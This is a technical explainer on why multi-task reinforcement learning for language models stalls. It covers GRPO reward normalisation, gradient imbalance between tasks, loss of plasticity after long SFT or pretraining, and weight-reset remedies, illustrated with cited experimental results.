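dJ2/dt = 2·J2²(1 − J2)² − J1(1 − J1)·J2(1 − J2)

The first term in each line is the task's own progress and the second is the harm from the other task. Task 2 gets worse whenever 2·J2(1 − J2) is smaller than J1(1 − J1). If the agent succeeds half the time at task 1, this happens when its success rate at task 2 is below about 15%. Schaul and colleagues call a region winner-take-all if training there improves one task and makes the other worse. An agent that is initially poor at both tasks, with no bias towards either, has about a 59% chance of starting in such a region.

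The winning task stops interfering once the agent has learned it, because J1(1 − J1) shrinks to zero as J1 approaches 1. By then the agent may hardly ever succeed at task 2, and it can learn only from actions it tries. Total performance improves most slowly near this point. Where the two success rates add up to 1, it rises at a speed of 2·J1²(1 − J1)², which is 0.125 when both rates are 50% and 0.0002, over 600 times slower, when they are 99% and 1%. On a learning curve, this looks like a plateau followed by a second rise.

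In simulations that began with low success rates, about a fifth of the runs passed through plateaus with a speed of 0.00001 or less. Even a plateau with a speed of about 0.0001 made learning take ten times as long as in a run where both tasks improved together. With eight tasks, agents typically learned about three before the first plateau and then the rest one at a time, each after a much longer wait than the last. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the last task takes longest because its performance has been declining for the longest time, and because any change that helps it is likely to harm one of the seven tasks already learned, whose updates then move the weights back.

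### Giving one task a larger reward

Schaul and colleagues gave both tasks the same reward, but their equations are easy to extend. If a success at task 1 earns w points instead of 1, its gradient grows by a factor of w, and the second equation becomes:

dJ2/dt = 2·J2²(1 − J2)² − w·J1(1 − J1)·J2(1 − J2)

Suppose the agent succeeds at task 1 half the time and at task 2 a fifth of the time. Then J1(1 − J1) is 0.25 and J2(1 − J2) is 0.16. With w = 1, the success rate on task 2 changes at a rate of 0.051 − 0.040 = +0.011, so it slowly improves. With w = 3, the rate is 0.051 − 0.120 = −0.069, so it gets worse. For any w above 2, an agent that succeeds at task 1 half the time gets worse at task 2, whatever its current success rate on task 2.

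In this model, the larger reward delays learning of task 2 but does no lasting damage. Suppose that, with w = 3, the agent's success rate has reached 99% on task 1 and fallen to 5% on task 2. Its success rate on task 2 is now rising again, at a rate of 0.003. Training can settle only at full success on both tasks.

If training on task 1 then stops, it no longer interferes with task 2, whose success rate J2 improves at 2·J2²(1 − J2)². This speed depends only on the current success rate. An agent that task 1 has driven down to 2% needs about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 20%. In a test that allows only brief training, it would do worse than a fresh agent, as would a network that had lost plasticity. But a fresh agent that started at 2% would be equally slow. The delay comes from a shortage of rewarded experience, so demonstrations of the right action would remove most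 of the delay.

In supervised training, where the agent receives the correct action in each situation instead of having to find it, the cosine between the gradients is still −1/2, but there are no plateaus. A task now changes the network more when the agent fails at it more often, so the weaker task has the larger effect. At the same success rates of 50% and 20%, task 2 improves at a rate of 0.176 when the tasks are weighted equally, and still improves, at 0.016, when task 1 is given three times the weight. Schaul and colleagues found that plateaus also disappeared when the agent chose its actions at random during training, or when each task had its own network.

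These comparisons suggest a way to diagnose why a task stalls in a larger agent. If the task still stalls in a separate network trained on the same fixed data, interference from other tasks can't be the cause. If it no longer stalls, either the other tasks or the agent's own poor data caused the stall, and changing one at a time can show which.

It is less clear how often this happens in large networks. Deeper and wider networks behaved much like the three-weight policy on the same small problem, but Schaul and colleagues note that some agents learn many tasks at once without visible plateaus, perhaps because the tasks help each other. In language models, *POPE* (2026) reports a similar stall on a hard problem when the model also trains on an unrelated easy one, and *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that most of the learning signal comes from problems a model can already solve.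 *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also found frequent conflicts between the gradients for mathematics and chat.

### Why a larger reward cancels out in GRPO

The factor w matters because it changes the balance between two tasks. For a single task, multiplying all the rewards often makes little difference to the policy even in ordinary policy-gradient training, since Wu, Sun and colleagues point out that Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. GRPO goes further and removes the scale separately for every prompt. Suppose we multiply all the rewards for one prompt by a positive number c. The group's mean and standard deviation both grow by the same factor, so:

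new advantage = (c × reward − c × mean) / (c × standard deviation) = old advantage

Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference either, because it raises the mean by the same amount. *ViRA* (2026) proves both results and notes that c can differ from prompt to prompt. If a correct proof earns 10 points and a correct sum earns 1, GRPO trains on them as if both earned 1. In practice the two may differ very slightly, because many implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

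The success rate does make a difference. For N answers of which k are correct, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an advantage of √((N − k)/k) for each correct answer and −√(k/(N − k)) for each wrong one. With eight answers, this gives:

| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Sum over correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
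| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

With 10 points per correct answer, the standard deviations would be 3.3, 5 and 0, and the advantages would be the same. An answer is reinforced most when it is the only correct one, but the prompt as a whole affects the update most when half the answers are correct.

According to *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), GRPO gives almost no weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes GRPO as favouring the easiest and hardest prompts. Both descriptions are right, because the second compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A prompt with one success in eight attempts gets about 66% as much weight as one with four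 in GRPO, compared with 44% in Dr. GRPO.

Leaving out the division also restores the effect of reward size. In Dr. GRPO, ten times the reward means ten times the advantage, so w works much as it did in the two-task example. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch also preserves the differences in reward size between prompts. Whether a large reward can crowd out other tasks therefore depends on whether the algorithm divides by each prompt's own standard deviation.

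We can apply GRPO's weighting to the two-task example if we assume very large groups of answers. With success rates of 50% on task 1 and 20% on task 2, task 2 improves at a rate of 0.048, however many points task 1 is worth. Task 2 gets worse only if its success rate is below about 7%, instead of 15%. GRPO therefore shrinks the winner-take-all region in this example but doesn't remove it. Real groups are also small, so if the model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and contribute nothing.

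### What makes a task strong in GRPO

Even if the size of the reward cancels out, a task can still dominate training if it supplies more of the prompts or is trained for more steps. When three quarters of the prompts come from task 1, the average gradient gives it three times the weight of task 2, much like w = 3. A task's influence also depends on its success rate, which changes during training. Once the model gets 99% of its attempts at a task right, about 92% of the groups of eight attempts are entirely correct, so the task has little further influence on training even if it keeps its share of the prompts.

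Tasks sampled equally often can still influence training unequally. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO, sampling each task with equal probability. In a mix of programming, mathematics, financial questions and a number puzzle, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. In a mix of three mathematics tasks, the squared length of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the others. At that maximum, arithmetic was in effect training at about 5.7 (√33) times the learning rate of the other tasks.

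The tasks with the largest gradients did not improve the most. Programming had some of the smallest gains in its mix, and arithmetic made the least progress in the second half of training. Wu, Samanta and colleagues also tried sampling tasks with larger gradients more often. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered average accuracy from 62.0% to 60.5% on the first mix and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the second. One smaller model did improve slightly on the mathematics mix.

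The size of the advantages, the success rates and the length of the prompts and answers did not explain the imbalance. Within a task, larger advantages tended to come with larger gradients, but the same advantage produced very different gradients in different tasks. Normalising rewards therefore equalises only one of the factors that determine the size of a task's gradients. These experiments measured gradients during joint training and did not test whether a dominant task makes the model slower to learn something new afterwards.

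### Several rewards for the same answer

Reward size also matters in GRPO when the algorithm adds up several rewards for each answer before normalising. Suppose one answer is correct but badly formatted and scores 1 + 0, while another is wrong but well formatted and scores 0 + 0.5. GRPO favours the correct answer. If we triple the formatting reward, the totals become 1 and 1.5, and GRPO favours the wrong one. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling can reverse the preference in this way. *Two is better than one* (2026) points out that each reward influences the sum in proportion to its standard deviation within a group, so the reward that varies more dominates.

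Normalising each reward separately before adding them prevents this, because each reward's scale then cancels out. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) uses this approach to fix a related problem. Suppose an answer can pass two tests, each worth 1 point, and the model samples two answers. If one answer passes neither test and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. It gives the same advantages if the second answer passes both tests, even though the difference in quality is larger. With separate normalisation, the advantages in the latter case become −2 and +2, before a final rescaling across the whole batch.

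In experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming, this method did better than normalising the sum. Merely dropping the division by the standard deviation did not help. In the tool-use task, a model trained without the division learned to call the right tools about as well but failed to learn the required format.

Separate normalisation still doesn't give a developer full control over which rewards the model prioritises. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrated on the easy one even if the harder one had a larger weight. Making the easy reward conditional worked better. For example, a short answer earned its bonus only if it was also correct. Adjusting the weights then affected the model's behaviour more as intended.

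## Language models trained too long before reinforcement learning

GRPO cancels the size of a reward, but it can learn from a prompt only if the model's answers earn different rewards. Pretraining and SFT affect both how varied those answers are and how easily the model's weights change. Several recent experiments extend one of these stages and then measure what the model can still learn. In almost all of them, the model spends the early training predicting text or imitating example answers. The experiment closest to reward training uses pairs of better and worse answers. These experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about the effects of a strongly rewarded first task.

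### Two epochs of imitation or 32

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to imitate 100,000 worked mathematics answers. They saved one checkpoint after 2 epochs (passes through the data) and another after 32. The learning rate stayed constant and there was no weight decay, so the checkpoints differed only in the length of training. Both then received the same GRPO training on mathematics.

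| Measure | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500, Pass@1 | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| MATH-500, Pass@K minus Pass@1 | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Five mathematics benchmarks, before GRPO | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Five mathematics benchmarks, after GRPO | 20.0% | 17.5% |

A developer choosing by Pass@1 would pick the 32-epoch checkpoint, which scored one point higher than the other on the five benchmarks before reinforcement learning but 2.5 points lower afterward. A ceiling on benchmark scores does not explain its smaller gain, since the other model reached a higher score.

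The entropy figures suggest one reason. Suppose every token were a choice between two options. A model with an entropy of 0.184 would pick the likelier option about 95.5% of the time, and one with an entropy of 0.024 would pick it about 99.6% of the time. Over an answer of 100 tokens, the first model would pick the likelier option at every token in only about 1% of answers, and the second in about 70%. Real uncertainty is spread less evenly across tokens, but a model with entropy as low as the second's will often give nearly the same answer eight times.

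Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in how much they can learn from reinforcement learning. For example, two models could each average 20% on ten problems, one with a 20% chance of solving each problem and the other always solving two and never solving the rest. With four attempts per problem, the first would solve 59% of the problems on average, and the second still only 20%. If GRPO sampled eight answers per problem, 83% of the first model's groups would contain both right and wrong answers. None of the second model's groups would, so GRPO would have no learning signal for that model.

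The 32-epoch model was far from this extreme. It solved 27.0% of MATH-500 problems in at least one of its K attempts, compared with 30.5% for the 2-epoch model. Its gradients were also larger than the 2-epoch model's throughout GRPO, so its training signal had not disappeared, but its weights moved less.

Weights can move little despite large gradients if the gradients keep changing direction. If a weight's gradient alternates between +10 and −10, the updates largely cancel, while a steady gradient of 1 moves the weight a long way, especially with Adam, which divides each update by the typical gradient size. Liu, Liu and colleagues think long SFT leaves the model in a sharp region, where the slope of the loss changes over short distances. Their main evidence is that a few weights had moved extremely far from the base model, which is not a direct measurement of curvature.

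Overconfidence may also make the gradients uneven. The gradient for a sampled token's own logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. That factor is 0.004 for a token with a probability of 99.6%, and 0.996 for an alternative with the remaining 0.4%, about 250 times as large. A few unlikely tokens would then dominate the update.

Liu, Liu and colleagues call the failure a loss of plasticity. Their comparison shows that 30 extra epochs of SFT harmed later learning, but it doesn't include the base model trained with GRPO alone, so it can't show whether SFT as a whole did harm. Each model also learned from its own answers, so the model with extra SFT may have done worse partly because its answers were less useful as training data.

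### When the answers stop differing

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a similar reversal in a programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They trained it for 1 to 5.8 epochs of SFT, then 400 steps of GRPO, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Longer SFT raised Pass@1 before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%, but lowered the peak Pass@10 during GRPO from 80.6% to 48.1%.

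The size of this effect depends on the measurement. The peak scores were measured with 20 samples per problem. In a separate evaluation with 128 samples, Pass@10 after GRPO was 59.7% with the shortest SFT and 55.3% with the longest, a much smaller gap than in the peak scores. All the Qwen checkpoints lost coverage in this evaluation, but the one with the longest SFT lost the most, 14.8 points compared with 6.7 for the shortest.

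To explain the failure, Aphale and Liu calculate how much the rewards in a group vary. If an answer earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the expected variance in a group of g answers is:

expected variance = p × (1 − p) × (g − 1) / g

With eight answers per group, more than half the groups have identical rewards once p falls below 8.3%. During GRPO, the Qwen model with the longest SFT fell to 2%, at which the expected variance is only 0.017. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which began GRPO at 35% to 41%, stayed well above 8.3%. Its Pass@10 rose slightly at every length of SFT and ended between 84% and 88%.

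The threshold can explain why a failing model stays stuck, but not why it began to fail. The Qwen model started GRPO at 18.7%, well above the 8.3% threshold. Groups with identical rewards produce no reward gradient, so they can't have pushed its success rate down. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay eroded the model's ability once the reward signal was weak, but this doesn't explain the initial fall. Neither a penalty for drifting from the reference policy nor label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions during SFT, rescued the model.

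Their account also differs from what happened in EvoLM-4B, whose gradients grew instead of vanishing. Long SFT may therefore hinder reward training in more than one way. Low entropy before GRPO is a useful but imperfect warning sign. In one Qwen run, the 3.8-epoch checkpoint had higher entropy than the 1.9-epoch checkpoint but did worse.

### Moving the weights back toward the base model

Liu, Liu and colleagues repair an overtrained checkpoint in two steps before GRPO begins. The first, base-anchored fusion, averages its weights with those of the base model:

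fused weight = α × overtrained weight + (1 − α) × base weight

Fusion with α = 0.5 halves every change that SFT made to the weights but keeps its direction. For example, a weight that SFT had moved from 0.20 to 0.60 moves back to 0.40.

The second step, attribution-guided neuron reset, targets the neurons that contribute most to overconfident predictions:

1. Run the base model and the overtrained model on the same example answers, and find the tokens where their entropies differ most.
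2. At each of these tokens, estimate how much every neuron adds to the logit of the token in the example answer.
3. Select the 1% of neurons that add the most at each token, and pool the selections.
4. In the fused network, return the selected neurons to their base-model weights.

For some neurons, the contribution in step 2 is easy to calculate. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to a token's logit, the neuron adds 1.5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 4.5. Other neurons affect the logit only through later calculations, so the method estimates their contribution by multiplying activation by gradient. The selected neurons clustered in the last few layers, mainly in the parts of the attention mechanism that determine what information it retrieves. The selected tokens were mostly words that link steps of reasoning.

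This method gives highly influential neurons back the weights that worked before SFT. It is almost the reverse of ReDo, which gives random weights to neurons that do very little.

| SFT checkpoint | Mathematics before GRPO | Mathematics after GRPO | Other subjects before GRPO | Other subjects after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 10.8% | 20.0% | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| 32 epochs | 11.8% | 17.5% | 8.3% | 12.2% |
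| 32 epochs, fusion only | not reported | 19.3% | not reported | 14.8% |
| 32 epochs, fusion and reset | 8.1% | 19.7% | 2.8% | 15.3% |

The repair lowered the overall average before GRPO from 10.0% to 5.4%, but raised the final average from 14.9% to 17.5%. The repaired model gained 12.1 points during GRPO, but part of that gain only made up for what the repair had removed, so the net benefit of the repair is the 2.6-point difference in final scores.

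Fusion alone accounts for 2.1 of those points, giving a final average of 17.0%. The evidence for neuron reset is weaker. Adding it raised the average to 17.5% when selecting 1% of neurons per token and 17.3% when selecting 2%, but lowered it to 16.7% at 0.5% and 15.6% at 4%. Liu, Liu and colleagues did not test neuron reset without fusion, and they do not report how much results varied across repeated runs.

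The gains in other subjects may mostly reflect the repaired model giving its answer in the required format more often. These gains come from three multiple-choice tests. After GRPO, the model scored 12.9% on GPQA-Diamond, 26.2% on ARC-Challenge and 6.9% on MMLU-Pro, while random guessing would score about 25% on the first two and at least 10% on the third.

A second experiment used Qwen3-8B, which scores far above chance on these tests. The repair made little difference to the average in other subjects, which was 60.5% with the repair, 59.9% without it and 60.3% after moderate SFT. It did help with the training task, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop. After GRPO, the overtrained model succeeded 70.3% of the time, the repaired one 77.0% and the moderately trained one 78.3%. On a similar airline task, however, the overtrained model did best, at 19.9%, compared with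 17.5% for the repaired one.

With the repair, the final score of the EvoLM checkpoint with only 2 epochs of SFT fell from 20.0% to 18.9% in mathematics and rose from 14.1% to 16.3% in other subjects. Moving closer to the base model therefore seems to trade some specialised skill for broader ability, whether or not SFT has gone on too long. A developer who still has an early checkpoint can get similar results more simply by using it. The repair is most useful when only the overtrained model and its base are available, and it takes a few minutes on one GPU.

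Another option is to change SFT itself. DFT is a variant that gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. After 32 epochs of DFT followed by GRPO, EvoLM-4B scored 18.3% in mathematics, modestly better than with ordinary SFT. *PriFT* (2026) also found that DFT produced a stronger model than ordinary SFT before reinforcement learning, but that the DFT model then improved less, especially in Pass@16. The method *PriFT* proposes, which keeps the model closer to its pretrained predictions, gave the best results overall. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that preserving entropy during SFT leads to higher scores after reinforcement learning.

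### Two hundred updates on one batch

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It can reuse stored pairs, much as an agent reuses a replay buffer. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to repeat the heavy priming experiment in a language model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one small batch of mathematics data 200 times, then trained it normally on the rest of the data.

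Even after training on all the data, the primed model had not caught up in mathematics with an identical model trained without priming. Both runs used the same prepared data, so poor exploration is an unlikely explanation. The experiment is close to a fresh-start comparison, but it covers only one model, and a longer run might have closed the gap. Performance in subjects such as health and psychology also changed, with or without priming, and Liu, Wang and colleagues interpret this change as forgetting.

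Their remedy, LoRR, uses each batch of prompts three times. Before each round of updates, it moves some of the weights partway back to their values at the start of DPO:

new weight = α × current weight + (1 − α) × initial weight

Mixing a model's weights after DPO with their values before DPO has been called shrink-and-perturb, although the original method adds random weights. Suppose DPO moves a weight from 0.80 to 1.00. Mixing the new value equally with the old one gives 0.90, which keeps half of the change DPO made. Mixing it equally with a random value of −0.50 gives 0.25. Doing this across the model also discards much of what it learned in pretraining, which a small set of preference pairs could not replace.

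Pulling toward the initial weights is therefore much safer, but it can't repair any neurons that pretraining has already made dormant, because they are dormant in the initial weights too. Random weights could make them active again.

Even a pull toward the initial model can remove too much. LoRR resets only the layers that combine the outputs of attention heads. When Liu, Wang and colleagues applied it to all layers, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 43.0% to 37.8%, almost the same as before DPO. They also varied α in the default layers:

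| α | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full return to the initial weights) | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 37.9% |
| 1 (no reset) | 41.7% | 36.1% |

The reset therefore added 1.3 and 1.8 points. LoRR also mixes older data with newly generated answers and adds some imitation to the preference training, so its total gain over ordinary DPO does not come from resets alone. Across six mathematics tests, the Llama model averaged 26.1% with DPO, 27.2% with three rounds of DPO on newly generated answers and 28.4% with LoRR. Two of the tests are very small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the six-test average by more than half a point.

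Liu, Wang and colleagues also counted dormant neurons, which they define as neurons whose activation varies little between tokens. In the Llama model, the share rose from 7% to 59% over 200 steps of DPO, but only to 17% with LoRR. In a Qwen model, it rose to 44% under DPO and then fell to 26% without any reset. By step 200, the weights had moved about equally far from their starting point with and without LoRR, so distance alone doesn't explain the difference in dormancy. They did not test how well the networks could learn a new task.

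A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference policy was competitive with resets. In the Qwen model, the strongest penalty averaged 39.6%, compared with 39.9% for LoRR in the same table. However, LoRR is listed at 37.95% on the same tests in another of the paper's tables, which would make the penalty better. In the Llama model, resets outperformed the penalty by about one point.

### How model size affects the onset

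Larger networks might have enough spare capacity to avoid the problem, but tests of LoRR on Qwen3 models show no clear pattern with model size. Its advantage over DPO on two mathematics tests was 7.6 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 12.5 points at 14 billion, but it did slightly worse than DPO at 1.7 billion and 8 billion. These differences measure the whole method, so they are weak evidence of how much plasticity each model had lost.

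Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied size more directly with their eight-language cycles and Vietnamese probe. Training on each language, and for each probe, lasted 5 billion tokens. They scored a probe by the area under the model's error curve, so a smaller area means faster learning.

Training on other languages usually helped the models learn Vietnamese at first, but further training eventually made them learn it more slowly. The table shows when this change occurred. Parameter counts exclude token embeddings.

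| Parameters | Language blocks before the turning point | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law, where T is the number of language blocks and P the number of parameters:

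T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Doubling a model's size multiplies the predicted onset of plasticity loss by 2^0.8269 = 1.77, so onset grows less than proportionally with size. The formula predicts onset at 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and at about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion.

These predictions go far beyond the data. The formula was fitted to only eight points, and some are far from the fitted line. For the 53-million-parameter model, it gives 32 blocks instead of the observed 54. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the data can't rule out an exponent of 1, which would make the delay proportional to size. The experiments show that larger models lasted longer, but they don't establish diminishing returns to size.

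The measured effects are also small. Learning efficiency changed by around 1% in many of the models, and the last language before the Vietnamese test could change it by more. In the 5-million-parameter model, the area was 1.7% larger after Russian than after English. To reduce this noise, the researchers located the turning points using only tests that followed Chinese, German or Russian. A model past its turning point may still learn Vietnamese faster than it did after the first cycle. The 27-million-parameter model reached its turning point after 80 billion tokens but did not fall below its first-cycle level until 320 billion.

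The three smallest models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese even when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not necessary for the decline. Mixing may still slow plasticity loss, because the 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens on the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the language changed abruptly.

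No single internal measurement explained the results. The average weight grew in the 53-million-parameter model while learning was still improving, and it shrank in the 106-million-parameter model for 12 cycles after learning had begun to decline. Dormant units accumulated in both models and made up more than 95% of one layer in the 53-million-parameter model. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which had the worst decline of the three examined in detail, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

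The researchers also looked for attention heads that spread their attention almost evenly over the text and heads that concentrated it on very few positions. The concentrated heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one. The researchers reset the optimiser at every change of language, so averages left over from earlier languages are not the explanation either.

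### Longer pretraining and more forgetting

The prediction of 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters is close to the point where a decline has been observed. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B from one pretraining run. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after training to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following them than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, which also fits the formula.

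The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two studies measured different things. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured how fast a model learns something new, while much of the harm in OLMo-1B was forgetting. Springer and colleagues separated the two effects in a model with 30 million parameters, choosing the best learning rate for each new task. On two of six tasks, very long pretraining eventually made the model worse at the new task. On four of the six, it made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting ordinary web text, which means the model had forgotten more.

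Their explanation is that long pretraining makes the weights more fragile. When they added random noise of the same size to models at different stages of pretraining, the models trained on more tokens were damaged more. More pretraining helps until fragility starts to grow faster than the base model improves. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning limits the damage, but it can also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

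Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In plain gradient descent, training becomes unstable when the sharpness of the loss exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. This limit is 200 at a rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001. A lower rate therefore lets the network settle in a much sharper region, where later updates disturb more of what it has learned. Language models use more complex optimisers, so the limit is only a guide. In models with about 1 billion parameters, they also found that fine-tuning at a higher rate caused more forgetting even when the error on the new task was the same.

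Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic, because they learn new features more readily and lose old ones more easily. Liu, Liu and colleagues also point to sharpness, but found that their overtrained model was hard to change. The type of later training may explain the difference. Fine-tuning provides a target for every token, while GRPO relies on noisy rewards and the model's own answers. The same model could therefore change too easily under fine-tuning but hardly at all under GRPO.

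Changes to pretraining can make a model easier to adapt, but they sometimes make the base model worse. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this trade-off for the learning rate. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar one for weight decay. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The best results came with more weight decay than the usual 0.1.

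In an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters, raising weight decay to 0.3 increased the pretraining error slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved reasoning after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the final score on the new task, which also depends on how useful the pretrained features are. Simple classifiers extracted a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from models with higher weight decay, so better features, rather than a greater ability to change, probably explain part of the benefit.

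The best setting also depended on the length of pretraining. It was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for the OLMo-2 model trained on 140. Han and colleagues warn that for much larger models with very long pretraining, a lower pretraining error may matter more than the extra plasticity.

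## Long reinforcement learning runs on easy and hard problems

Reward training usually raises a language model's accuracy on a single attempt, but a long run can shrink its coverage. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a version of primacy bias in which the early experience is pretraining, which ties the model to features that suit familiar problems. They could not control what large language models saw in pretraining, so they first tested the idea on a small image classifier.

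### A digit classifier with an uneven history

The classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. In pretraining, the i-th most common digit appeared with probability proportional to i^(−β), so a larger β means a more uneven mix. With β = 1.2, the most common digit supplies about 41% of the examples and the least common about 2.6%. Nguyen and colleagues then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for naming the right digit and 0 otherwise. They compared training on mostly common digits (easy), mostly rare digits (hard), and all digits equally.

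The pretrained network lost coverage on the easy and equal sets. On the hard set its coverage rose at first and then fell, while its error on the common digits climbed steadily. A network that began GRPO with random weights lost no coverage. More uneven pretraining also made the network slower to learn the rare digits and left more of its weights unchanged.

The random network is an imperfect baseline because it also explores more. It gives each digit about a 10% chance, so about 81% of groups of 16 guesses would include the right one. If pretraining has cut the chance of a rare digit to 1%, only 15% of groups would include it. The pretrained network might learn rare digits slowly because it seldom guesses them, even if its weights can change freely. Training both networks on the correct labels would remove this difference in exploration.

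### The lazy regime

Nguyen and colleagues build on the account of warm starts by Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, in which a network fits new data by recombining old features. The extreme case is the lazy regime, where a first-order approximation around the starting weights describes the trained model well:

approximate output = starting output + slope at the start × change in weights

A model with one weight, w, and an output of w² has an output of 9 and a slope of 6 at w = 3. If training moves w to 3.1, the linear approximation at w = 3 gives 9.6, and the true output is 9.61. If training moves w to 5, the approximation gives 21, and the true output is 25. In a large network, a close match between the approximation and the true output suggests that training has hardly changed the features.

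Nguyen and colleagues tested this on publicly released models. They measured the KL divergence between each model's output probabilities and those of its approximation. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Trained model | Method | Divergence from approximation | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 17.95 | 69.5% |
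| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| GT-Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Polaris-4B | DAPO, a GRPO variant | 0.052 | 79.3% |

A divergence of 0.06 means that the model gives its typical outputs about 6% more probability than the approximation does. A divergence of 12.73 means that it gives them over 300,000 times as much. The features of the reward-trained models had also shifted much less than those of the SFT models.

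This is good evidence that these runs stayed in the lazy regime, but it doesn't show that the models were unable to leave it. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and Nguyen and colleagues did not control for how far the weights of the SFT and reward-trained models had moved.

The share of unchanged weights is a poorer guide. Klear-Reasoner kept more of its weights than either of the 1.5B GRPO models, but its divergence was more than 140 times theirs. Rounding also hides many changes. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the 16-bit format that training commonly uses for weights can't record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.1 may need around 130 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changes. *The Path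 Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only exaggerates a real pattern, in which the structure of the pretrained weights steers reward training towards some weights and away from others.

### Training on easy or hard problems alone

For the main language-model experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They discarded the problems that the trained model never solved and ranked the rest by its accuracy. They then trained separate copies of the original model on easy or hard problems for 512 steps. Accuracy on the training problems rose clearly for the easy ones and barely for the hard ones. Coverage on three test sets showed a different pattern:

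| Pass@128 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy problems only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard problems only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

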